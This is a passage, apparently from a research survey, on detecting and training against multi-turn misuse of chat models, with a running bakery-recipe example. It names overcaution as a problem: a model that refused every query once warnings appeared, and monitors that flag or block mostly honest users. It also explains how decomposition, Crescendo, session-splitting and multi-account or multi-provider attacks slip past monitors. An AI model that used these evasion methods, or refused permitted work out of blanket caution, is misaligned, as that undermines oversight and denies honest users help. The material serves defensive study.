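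They measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. With windows of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations but only 0.76 against the real ones. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of them and 90.9% of the real ones.

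Conversation length may explain part of this increase, since most of the synthetic conversations had only two turns and longer ones have more windows that could cross the threshold. Some of the alarms may also have been justified. The WildChat sample included jailbreak templates, which the researchers left in because real traffic contains them. Even so, a developer who relied on the synthetic test would have deployed a detector that flagged nearly everyone.

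The table shows the AUC against real conversations for different windows, attacks and models. The row for Crescendo, the gradual escalation method discussed earlier, covers 149 successful attacks.

| Attacks | Model | One message | Three messages | All messages together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Crescendo | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
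| Written by people | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The best result came from scoring each message alone, which caught only 51% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%. On Llama, adding context made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the few that matter. On Qwen, context helped slightly, but no setting did much better than guessing.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector generally scored successful Crescendo attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The researchers attribute this largely to the detector scoring only the user's messages, while the harmful material in a Crescendo attack tends to appear in the model's answers. This tendency is stronger in topic expansion, so a detector that ignores the answers is probably a poor choice for it.

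### Why harmless conversations need to be difficult

A chemistry student preparing for an exam may ask about reaction rates, then industrial history, then toxicology, because the course covers all three. A detector trained only on attacks and casual chat may learn to treat any long technical conversation that changes subject as an attack. Training on hard negatives, which are harmless conversations that resemble attacks, is meant to prevent this. When the harmless examples are also long, technical and varied, the detector has to learn to distinguish attacks by other features.

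The Zscaler researchers saw this problem when they removed the part of their classifier that looks back at individual words. With only the summaries of each turn, the classifier flagged 5.1% of harmless conversations, up from 2.8%. They explain that patterns typical of escalation also occur in ordinary instructional conversations, where each question builds on the last.

Of the 8,182 harmless conversations in their test, about 1,400 could count as hard negatives. Some resembled attacks in structure or were unusually long. Others contained polite follow-up questions, which a detector can confuse with a user pressing on after a refusal. Another 382 dealt with sensitive subjects, with computer security as the main example.

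The researchers report only one false-alarm rate for all the harmless conversations, 2.8%, or about 231 false alarms. The classifier could have flagged half of the 382 sensitive conversations and still had that overall rate. A developer would need separate rates for each group to know how the classifier treats students and specialists.

*TRACE* takes a more targeted approach, starting with 600 requests that sound harmful but are safe to answer. It uses a language model to write up to three earlier exchanges leading towards each request. The subject becomes more sensitive during these conversations, but the right response is still to help. A model trained on them can learn that escalation alone doesn't prove bad intent.

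For topic expansion, the most useful hard negatives would be real conversations in which students or researchers moved between neighbouring fields. Synthetic ones may be too tidy, as the GradSafe results suggest. But even perfect training data has a limit, which follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of attack after reading *C* = odds before × Pr(*C* | attacker) / Pr(*C* | honest user)

If an honest apprentice is just as likely as a thief to have conversation *C* with the bakery assistant, the fraction is 1 and reading the conversation doesn't help tell them apart. A detector can help only if attackers do something that honest users do less often, such as returning repeatedly to details that bear on one product.

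### Ten attacks in a million conversations

How useful a detector is depends as much on how common attacks are as on how accurate it is. Attacks that seek dangerous specialist knowledge are presumably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles one million conversations and ten of them are attacks. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless conversations.

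The table shows the same calculation with the published rates for two of the designs. It omits *TRACE* because its results don't give the two rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Zscaler classifier | 9 | 28,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| GradSafe, best setting | 5 | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

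In Zscaler's own test, 95.9% of the alarms were real attacks. The difference arises entirely because 42% of the test conversations were attacks, compared with 0.001% in the example.

The mix of training data also affects the classifier's scores. About half of its training conversations were attacks, so it learned to estimate probabilities for traffic with that proportion of attacks. If a score of 0.99 is accurate for such traffic, the evidence in the conversation favours an attack by about 100 to 1. If only ten in a million conversations were attacks, the actual probability of an attack would be about 0.1%.

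A detector that catches nine attacks in a million conversations can raise only nine false alarms if half of its alarms are to be real. None of these tests is large enough to confirm a rate that low. Even if the Zscaler classifier had raised no false alarms on its 8,182 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly have been as high as 370 per million. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below nine per million would take about 333,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

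How much the false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. If it blocks an answer, the 90% detector denies answers in 10,000 honest conversations to stop nine attacks. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each alarm, the review takes more than 800 hours. If the alarm only sends the conversation to a more careful automated check, the extra computation is modest. A second detector with the same rates would reduce the false alarms to about 100 and still catch eight of the ten attacks, provided its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The mistakes would probably be related, because a chemistry student's conversation could easily trigger both detectors.

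### Layers in deployed systems

Developers can therefore use a fast check to choose which conversations to examine with a slower one. In a simple version, the fast check is a topical classifier, which identifies a conversation's subject without judging its purpose. If 2% of the million conversations are about biology and these include all ten attacks, the slower detector has to examine only 20,000 conversations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would raise 200 false alarms instead of 10,000. The real number would probably be higher, because harmless conversations about biology are harder to tell from attacks than harmless conversations about holidays. Nearly all the false alarms would fall on people interested in biology.

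Anthropic has published detailed results for a layered system of this general kind, although its first layer looks for signs of harm as well as subject matter. Cunningham and colleagues developed an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the conversation before it. This classifier took about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so the researchers put a smaller one in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on about 10%. The smaller classifier doesn't block anything itself, so the system can tolerate frequent errors from it.

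In the final version, the first layer is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the chat model's internal values. The model has already computed these values to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over a run of consecutive tokens so that one unusual word would not get a whole answer flagged. The second layer combines the probe with a separate classifier. The complete system uses less than a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier alone needs.

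Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The first generation of Anthropic's classifiers had refused 0.38%. A rate of 0.05% is 500 flags per million exchanges, so if only ten of those exchanges were attacks, at least 490 of the 500 flags would be false. That is about a twentieth of the false alarms from the 1% detector.

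Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a single method that drew out detailed answers to all eight. Testers in the main programme had found no such method against an earlier two-layer version either, although they found serious weaknesses in it at a higher rate. Experts working outside the programme did find such methods against that earlier version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The tests counted only detailed answers to restricted questions, so they don't show whether the system would detect a user who assembled the same knowledge from permitted answers, even though it has the earlier conversation as context.

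OpenAI relies more on reasoning models. *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (Gülen, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the company introduced what it called a safety-focused reasoning monitor for biological and chemical threats. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, monitors now cover every product that uses its frontier models. If a monitor flags biological content as unsafe, it blocks the answer and triggers an automated review, followed by human review if necessary. OpenAI can then suspend the account.

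OpenAI has released a related model, gpt-oss-safeguard, to outside developers, and it gives some idea of how a reasoning monitor works. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that the model receives a written policy along with a message, an answer or a whole chat, and returns a decision with its reasoning. A developer can change what the model looks for by editing the policy. Larkfield, for instance, could add a sentence about remarks that narrow down the souring ingredient, without collecting thousands of examples and training a new classifier.

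Reasoning does not always make a monitor more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform its reasoning model. It also warns that the model can be slow and require a lot of computing power, which is another reason to put a faster, less compute-intensive filter in front of it.

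OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak results for the model without its production safeguards, so it is difficult to tell how much the company's classifiers add. OpenAI also tested the model on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent, and reports clear gains over earlier models. These conversations pose the same detection problem as topic expansion, but a person in crisis probably leaves different signs from someone collecting technical details.

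According to *Risky Business*, from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI expects that a biological attacker would need to ask questions for weeks or months. This would give a detector many chances to spot the attacker, but a detector that sees only one conversation at a time would have to start again with each new chat.

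## Linking evidence across sessions and accounts

A user who starts a new chat still has the answers from the old one. Suppose the rival cook asks Larkfield's assistant about the founder on Monday, fruit pulps on Wednesday and delivery months the following week, each time in a new chat. Each transcript contains only one harmless question, so even a perfect reviewer who read each transcript in isolation would have nothing to flag.

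In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much attackers can gain from this. They split two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a simple weapon, into subtasks and gave the same subtasks to nine models in three ways. Attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs when all the subtasks came in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. Refusals also became less common among the failed runs.

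Because the subtasks stayed the same, the increase is good evidence that separate sessions hide intent, though two of the nine models showed no meaningful rise. A model judge scored the runs, and success meant fulfilling half of a checklist, a threshold that Isak and Dressman call a convention. The attack was a form of decomposition, so the result applies to topic expansion only by analogy.

### What a safeguard with memory does

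A safeguard with memory keeps a record of past exchanges. When a new message arrives, it retrieves the related ones, updates its estimate of how likely the user is to intend harm, and escalates the case if that estimate is high enough. When the cook asks about delivery months, it would retrieve the earlier answers about the founder and the fruit pulps and assess all three together.

Having a model reread a user's whole history before every answer would be slow and expensive, so researchers have tried several kinds of shorter record.

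| Design | What the record holds | Whose activity it links |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | The latest exchanges | One user's |
| Suspicion buffer | The exchanges with the highest suspicion scores | One user's |
| Checklist | The components of known attacks that the user has obtained | One user's |
| Clusters | Suspicious exchanges, grouped by similarity | Many accounts' |

### A benchmark of covert misuse

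Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested the first two designs in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They first needed better questions, because existing ones were often so easy that an attacker wouldn't need a strong model, or so mild that strong models answered them anyway. Two Claude models, for instance, answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on its answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions. They relied on agreement between models instead of expert checking, so some of the answers marked correct may be mistakes that all three models share.

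A weak model without safeguards then used decomposition to get help from a strong model. The researchers define misuse uplift as

uplift = *r*<sub>attack</sub> − *r*<sub>weak</sub>

where *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of questions the attacker gets right with the strong model's help and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the weak model's share alone. GPT-5 gave correct answers to only 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, and the best of four ordinary jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. An improved decomposition attack reached 50.6%. When the weak model also answered the parts itself, it scored about 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most of the gain therefore came from GPT-5's answers. The 2024 leakage experiment lacked this comparison.

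Single prompts from these attacks were hard to recognize. A guard model separated them from harmless sub-questions with an AUC of 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. Brown and colleagues then simulated users with 10 to 400 past queries, kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts in a buffer, and had a second model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama-3-70B read the buffer, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained guard model did. This suggests that a record of past prompts is most useful to a model that can reason about its contents.

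The rolling window worked when harmful queries were frequent, but failed when enough harmless ones pushed them out of it. The buffer did better. When one query in 1,000 was harmful and the threshold caught 90% of the harmful cases, 14% of the buffer's alarms were correct, compared with 0.3% when the detector scored prompts separately. The paper calls the remaining 86% a false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of honest users who would trigger an alarm.

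The simulated histories were random draws of prompts, whereas real users have reasons for what they ask next. An apprentice's questions about raising agents, for example, would follow a course or a recipe. The benchmark doesn't show whether the buffer could distinguish such a sequence from an attack.

### A checklist of what the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's own detector, also called Magnet, keeps no score of suspicion. Experts first list the components that each known attack requires. After every session, a model reads only the assistant's answers and marks which components they contain. The user's record is the union of these marks:

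*V* = *v*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *v*<sub>2</sub> ∨ … ∨ *v*<sub>n</sub>

Each *v* is a row of ones and zeros for one session, and ∨ means that a component counts as obtained if any session supplied it. The detector flags a user whose record contains a large enough share of any one attack's components. For the ginger cake, the components might be the spices, the raising agent, the quantities and the baking time. Harmless sessions neither add to the record nor dilute it.

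Isak and Dressman compared this method with two others on 336 scenarios. The harmless scenarios included failed attacks as well as ordinary chats.

| Detector | Attacks detected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Checklist | 75.0% | about 95% |

Looking across sessions made a large difference, but which of the two kinds of record was used mattered much less. If half of the scenarios were attacks, as the percentages suggest, the checklist caught five more attacks than the 20-message record did.

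The checklist is also weak against topic expansion because it covers only attacks that experts have broken down in advance and checks for finished components. A remark about the founder's years in a spice port is a clue to the sauce but not a component of it, so the detector would probably mark nothing, even though the clue halves the cook's list of ingredients. The record also never shrinks, so an honest chemistry teacher who uses the service for years could slowly fill in a checklist with unrelated entries.

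### Linking separate accounts

Because a user can get a new record by opening a new account, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, compare activity across accounts. Their monitor scores how suspicious each request is and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds the request to a cluster of similar ones from other users. If a request looks suspicious, or if enough moderately suspicious ones collect in a cluster, a language model reads the most relevant requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. About 99% of requests skip this last step and are barely delayed.

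The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic that came mostly from coding agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Attacks caught, with links between accounts | Attacks caught, without links | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–87% | 75% | about 2–3% |
| 100 | 66% | 55% | 1.5% |

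Linking accounts helped in both settings, but both monitors did worse when harmful conversations were rarer. On a real service, harmful conversations would be far rarer than one in 100. If its refusal rate stayed the same, the monitor would refuse almost 15,000 of every million harmless conversations.

Six testers with full access to the monitor then spent two months attacking it. They found that ambiguous examples could stay in a cluster for too long and cause false alarms about later users. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response, but any comparison between unrelated users carries some risk of false alarms, since thirty students with the same homework, for example, would send similar questions from thirty accounts.

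Topic expansion may be harder to catch by clustering than the attacks in the study. Clustering works when related requests resemble one another, but a user who broadens a conversation asks about subjects that differ on the surface. Questions about the spice trade and about factory deliveries would probably end up in different clusters, so no model would read them together.

### Timing, and a common test for monitors

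A monitor also has to act at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) proposes a common test for this. It covers AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, and defines two threats, decomposition attacks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for example inside an email it opens.

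The benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. Each harmful transcript has a marked harm window, which begins when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first alarm falls within the window. The table shows results for three of the 17 monitor configurations, all with the same underlying model and a threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

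| What the monitor judges | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection | Alarm in the window, decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% |
| Quotations that another model picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% |

The first monitor recognized decomposition well but usually raised the alarm too early, and it did little better than guessing on injections. The third monitor's results are encouraging for safeguards with memory, because it was almost as accurate with a few extracts as the others were with complete transcripts, and its timing was the best. However, it still failed to raise an alarm at the right time for half of the decomposition attacks.

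In a harder version of the decomposition test, Pramod and colleagues inserted harmless requests between about half of the harmful steps. The share of attacks detected fell by only one to five percentage points. But all the steps were in one transcript, so the result is weak evidence about detection when the steps are weeks apart. The test also allowed a generous false-alarm rate of up to 10%. With a 2% limit, five of the six main results for this model had no usable threshold.

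Topic expansion alone falls outside the benchmark's definition of harm. The labelling instructions exclude general research and reading public information, and the window starts only when an agent does something harmful. A conversation that only supplied information would have no window, whatever the user later did with it.

### Ten exchanges that each double the odds

The Bayes calculation for a single conversation extends to a longer record. If exchanges are independent, each one multiplies the odds by its own ratio *L*, which is how much more common such an exchange is among attackers than among honest users:

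odds after = odds before × *L*<sub>1</sub> × *L*<sub>2</sub> × … × *L*<sub>n</sub>

Suppose the odds start at one in 100,000 and each suspicious exchange doubles them. Ten exchanges multiply the odds by 1,024, raising them to 0.01024, which is a probability of about 1%.

| Independent exchanges that double the odds | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 15 | 25% |
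| 20 | 91% |

Real exchanges are rarely independent. Someone who has just asked about one raising agent is likely to ask about another, whatever their purpose, so the second question adds little evidence. The correct ratio for each exchange compares attackers with honest users who have already asked the same earlier questions. If the ten exchanges came from two projects, and only the first question in each added evidence, the odds would double twice and the probability would be 0.004%. A safeguard that treated all ten as independent would overstate the odds by a factor of 256.

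Keeping a record of only suspicious exchanges also makes long-term honest users look like attackers. Suppose a certain kind of question makes up 10% of an attacker's messages and 5% of an honest user's, so that each one doubles the odds that the user is an attacker. An honest user with 400 exchanges will have asked about 20 such questions, which together multiply the odds by about a million. But each of the other 380 exchanges lowers the odds by about 5%, and including them leaves the odds about 800 times lower than at the start. Discarding harmless exchanges prevents an attacker from hiding among them, but it also removes this evidence in honest users' favor. A provider could reduce the problem by comparing each user with honest users whose histories are equally long.

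### Responding to a 1% suspicion

If a provider banned everyone whose probability of misuse had reached 1%, about 99 of every 100 banned users would be honest. An action is worthwhile, roughly, when

*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × cost to an honest user

where *p* is the probability of misuse. At 1%, the harm prevented has to be at least 99 times the cost to an honest user. One could object that this is easily true of a mass-casualty weapon, so a ban would be justified. But a narrower answer, without the specific detail, prevents much of the same harm and costs the honest user far less. Human review can then settle whether anything stronger is necessary. The reviewer needs the full history, including the harmless exchanges, and an explanation of the alarm. The checklist is useful here because it shows which components the user has obtained.

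Some published designs restrict users more than the evidence justifies. In the 2025 benchmark, an alarm from Brown and colleagues' buffer blocks all of the user's later requests, even though most alarms were wrong when harmful queries were rare. OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra refuse requests on a broader range of dual-use subjects for users it has flagged, which is closer to proportionate, provided that people can get the flag removed.

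In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a cyber-espionage campaign against about thirty targets, whose attackers split their work into tasks that looked like ordinary security checks. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. It then banned the accounts involved. The 2025 benchmark paper cites the case as evidence that providers can enforce their rules by account, but adds that Anthropic didn't explain how the attackers spread their activity across identities. The case therefore doesn't show how well a provider can link accounts that someone has deliberately kept separate.

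### Privacy, retention and shared accounts

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and giving it memory makes the surveillance more intrusive. A record of someone's questions over several months can reveal an illness, a legal problem or an unpublished invention. People who know the record exists may also avoid asking legitimate questions.

A provider can reduce the intrusion by storing less. It could keep only a checklist of ones and zeros and delete the text after each session. But a reviewer could not then check whether the marks were correct, and a user appealing a decision would have no evidence to cite. Keeping text only for exchanges above a suspicion threshold is a compromise, though it again leaves out the harmless context.

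Choosing how long to keep records involves a similar tradeoff. OpenAI expects a biological attacker to need weeks or months of questions, so a record that expires after a few days would miss many of them. A permanent record would keep accumulating harmless questions that happen to resemble an attack. Giving old entries less weight and eventually deleting them would limit both problems, but it would also help an attacker who spreads questions over a longer period.

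When several people share an account, their combined record can look suspicious even if no one has done anything suspicious. In a test kitchen with one login, one cook might ask about fruit pulps, another about products without citrus and a third about deliveries. Their combined record would look like the rival's. Separate identifiers for each person using a business account would help. For a household account, the provider could require stronger evidence before acting.

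Linking accounts makes such mistakes more likely. For instance, a whole university may share an internet address. Isak and Dressman suggest investigating whether payment details, devices and internet addresses can reveal one person behind several accounts, but they did not test any of these. Brown and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that changing accounts at least takes an attacker time and money, and may itself look unusual. They also suggest stricter identity or payment checks, which would make accounts harder to replace but would reduce every customer's anonymity.

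### Several providers, and models with none

An attacker can also divide the questions among providers, so that each holds only part of the history. Isak and Dressman expect that sending each subtask to the model least likely to refuse it would succeed more often than the single-provider attacks they tested.

Sharing information would help providers respond. Reports such as Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign already let other companies learn what an attack looked like. In a February 2025 report, OpenAI similarly described people using its models at each stage of fraudulent job applications. But these reports appear after the event and describe methods. To recognize one person's questions at two companies during an attack, the companies would have to exchange identifiers or parts of users' histories. If they shared this information about users with a 1% probability of misuse, almost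 everyone they reported would be honest, and a user could lose access to all of the companies because of one company's mistake. It would be safer to share identifiers only after human review has confirmed an attack.

People can run open-weight models privately, so no provider sees the conversation. The 2025 benchmark gives some idea of how much this matters, because the researchers repeated the decomposition attack with stronger open models in place of the weak one and measured how much GPT-5 added on the biology questions.

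| Open-weight model | Correct alone | Correct with GPT-5's help |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% |

Llama's low score when used alone is partly due to refusals, which attackers can remove from an open model by further training. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5, so monitoring GPT-5 accounts would not have protected these questions from someone who already had Qwen3-235B. The comparison somewhat favours Qwen3, because a Qwen3 model was one of the three whose agreement determined the correct answers. With Gemini 2.5 in place of GPT-5, Qwen3-235B's score rose to 85%. Brown and colleagues add that a company's service may still be faster or have better tools than the same model run at home.

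## Training the model to keep its limits, and removing hazardous knowledge

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the only protection is what the developer built into it. Developers can train a model to withhold certain answers even late in a long conversation, or they can try to keep the hazardous knowledge out of it. Hung and colleagues point out that safety training teaches a model when to withhold information but doesn't teach it to forget that information.

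### Where to put the safe answer

Ordinary safety training pairs a harmful request with a refusal. When training on conversations, the developer also has to decide which turn should get the safe answer. Suppose the rival cook asks Larkfield's assistant about the founder, then fruit pulps, then delivery months, and finally the souring ingredient. If training changes only the last answer, the assistant learns to refuse at the end but still reveals the earlier clues. If training also makes the earlier answers more guarded, the cook learns less, but the assistant may become evasive with ordinary customers.

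Yan and colleagues change both early and late answers in MUSE-D, the defensive half of their framework. They ran their automated attack on Llama-3-8B and collected the unsafe answers that ended successful attacks, along with answers from earlier turns that often led to success. If ten simulated conversations passed through the same answer about fruit pulps and six ended in a jailbreak, that turn would have a risk ratio of 0.6. They kept every turn whose ratio exceeded a threshold. The model then rewrote each collected answer to be safer, which produced pairs of answers to the same conversation.

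Their training method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. For one pair, the loss that training reduces is

loss = −log σ(β(Δ<sub>safe</sub> − Δ<sub>unsafe</sub>))

Each Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The constant β sets how sharply the loss responds to these changes, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both changes are zero, so the loss is about 0.69. It falls as the safer answer's log-probability rises relative to the other's.

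The table shows attack success rates and MT-Bench scores (out of 10). MT-Bench tests open-ended answers in short conversations. Each cell lists the results for the original model, the model after standard DPO and the model after MUSE-D, in that order.

| Model | ActorAttack | MUSE's own attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14% → 4% → 1% | 36% → 3.5% → 1.5% | 7.14 → 6.96 → 6.71 |
| Llama-3-70B | 13% → 4.5% → 4% | 44.5% → 7% → 5.5% | 7.98 → 7.98 → 7.94 |
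| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% → 38.5% → 14.5% | 78.5% → 54.5% → 47.5% | 7.96 → 7.99 → 7.83 |

Standard DPO accounts for nearly all the improvement on the two Llama models. MUSE-D's additional benefit is clearest on Qwen against ActorAttack, the tested attack most similar to topic expansion. All the training conversations came from Llama-3-8B, which may explain why MUSE's own attack still succeeded against Qwen almost half the time.

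Yan and colleagues report no significant loss of general ability, and scores in mathematics, science and general knowledge changed little. But on MT-Bench, the test most like an ordinary conversation, all three models scored lowest after MUSE-D. None of these tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

MUSE-D can also miss risky turns in topic expansion. It treats an early turn as risky only if the model later fails to refuse the restricted question, so it would not flag an answer that halves the cook's list of ingredients unless that answer also weakened the later refusal.

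### Different answers for early and late turns

An early turn in a widened conversation seldom needs a refusal. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) separates latent-risk turns, the intermediate steps that support a jailbreak, from direct-harm turns, where the jailbreak happens, and rewrites the two differently. Training on both kinds reduced attack success more than training on direct-harm turns alone. The paper also reports that the distinction avoids unnecessary refusals. For Larkfield, this could mean giving a friendly but less specific answer about deliveries and refusing only when the cook asks for the ingredient.

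Trainers also have to choose what to reward. Many methods have a judge model score the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) notes that the trained model inherits the judge's errors and can learn to exploit them, and that a similar judge may later measure the model's success. These problems are probably worst in technical subjects, where judges are least reliable. *ShallowDefend* instead has the model commit to a decision about the conversation and rewards it when the decision matches a known label.

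This removes the judge but makes the labels more important. Topic expansion is hard to label because the apprentice and the thief may have had the same conversation. The paper also tested only scripted attacks, replayed unchanged, and calls adaptive attackers an open problem.

### The defences in Hung and colleagues' study

Hung and colleagues tested two defences against their own attack. Both are meant to let the model join the academic discussion but leave out harmful specifics.

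For the first, they wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, the OpenAI model that judges text against written rules. It classifies the conversation and writes guidance on how to respond, which the chat model receives along with the conversation. This defense reduced the attack's success on Qwen3-8B from 100% to 61%. It was unusable on Llama-3-8B because the model refused every query, harmful or not, once the warnings appeared.

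The second defence trains the model to respond this way without guidance. The researchers attacked Qwen3-8B with the safeguard switched on, using 100 harmful goals and three research papers as context. They kept the safe conversations and had another model rewrite the unsafe ones, which gave them about 900 training examples.

| Model | Attack success | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
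|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 66% | 73.0% → 72.5% | 88.2% → 88.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 83% → 74% | 64.7% → 62.7% | 75.5% → 72.1% |

The trade-off was favourable on Qwen3-8B, but Llama-3-8B lost 3.4 points in mathematics while attack success fell by only nine points. These benchmarks don't measure how helpful the model remains to a chemist or a virologist.

The way the researchers rewrote unsafe answers may have limited the benefit. They told the rewriting model to make harmful passages less direct while preserving as much of their meaning as possible, and to delete content only where necessary. Some of the supposedly safe examples may therefore have kept the restricted information in milder words. For topic expansion, this would be a serious flaw, because the user wants the information whether or not it sounds like instructions.

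The researchers tested whether the training generalized by using two context papers that were absent from the training data. But they drew the harmful goals from the same 100-goal benchmark that had supplied the training goals. The test therefore doesn't show how the model handles goals outside that benchmark, and a user who broadens a conversation may want something the developer never listed.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

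When a model is trained to refuse harmful requests, its response depends on what the user seems to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how OpenAI moved away from this approach for GPT-5. They found that the older model o3 could refuse a question that sounded malicious but fully answer a neutrally worded request for the same information.

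Safe-completion training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving safe general guidance, and declining with an explanation and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores the answer's helpfulness *h* and another its safety *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. A severe violation of the safety policy makes *s* zero and removes the whole reward, while a minor violation only reduces the reward. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test used to be whether a request sought instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model should still refuse if a user openly states a harmful purpose.

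Suppose the cook asks Larkfield's assistant what makes the sauce sour. With invented scores, the rewards might be as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names tamarind | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Declines without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explains how souring agents work in sauces generally | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Gives the same explanation and adds that Larkfield uses an imported fruit pulp | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

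As intended, the general explanation gets a much higher reward than a bare refusal. But the answer with a hint gets a slightly higher reward still, because the gain in helpfulness outweighs the penalty. To prevent this, the safety model would have to score the hint below 0.67. A graduated penalty therefore protects against accumulation only if the safety model scores small disclosures low enough for the penalty to outweigh the added helpfulness.

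The OpenAI researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with safe completion and one with refusals. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. In a separate comparison on prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

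In the controlled experiment, the two versions were equally safe on 620 prompts related to biological risk, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Among the released models' unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. These two models differ in much more than their safety training, so that training may not explain the whole gap.

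### Limiting detail when a conversation drifts

Answer-based training suits topic expansion because it relies less on guessing the user's purpose, and a broadened conversation gives little evidence of that purpose. The bakery assistant can still recognize that explaining raising agents in general is harmless but revealing the chain's exact quantities is not. It can apply the same limit on the first turn and the fiftieth, whether the user is an apprentice or a thief.

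The main results from Yuan and colleagues include no multi-turn attacks, so the best evidence on conversations comes from Hung and colleagues. They attacked GPT-5.2, which they describe as using safe completions, and succeeded in 93% of attempts, the lowest rate among the seven models they tested. When they limited the attack to one wording at each step instead of eight, the success rate fell to 54% on GPT-5.2 but stayed at 100% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Safe completions may have contributed to GPT-5.2's resistance, but it also had input classifiers, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

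Another problem is that the reward covers one answer at a time, so the four answers that together reveal tamarind would each have a safety score near 1. A developer could instead use the leakage measure to lower the score according to how much the whole conversation has disclosed. This is easier in training than in deployment, because the developer chooses the secret and can give it to the grader. However, a model trained this way might also withhold harmless details from honest users.

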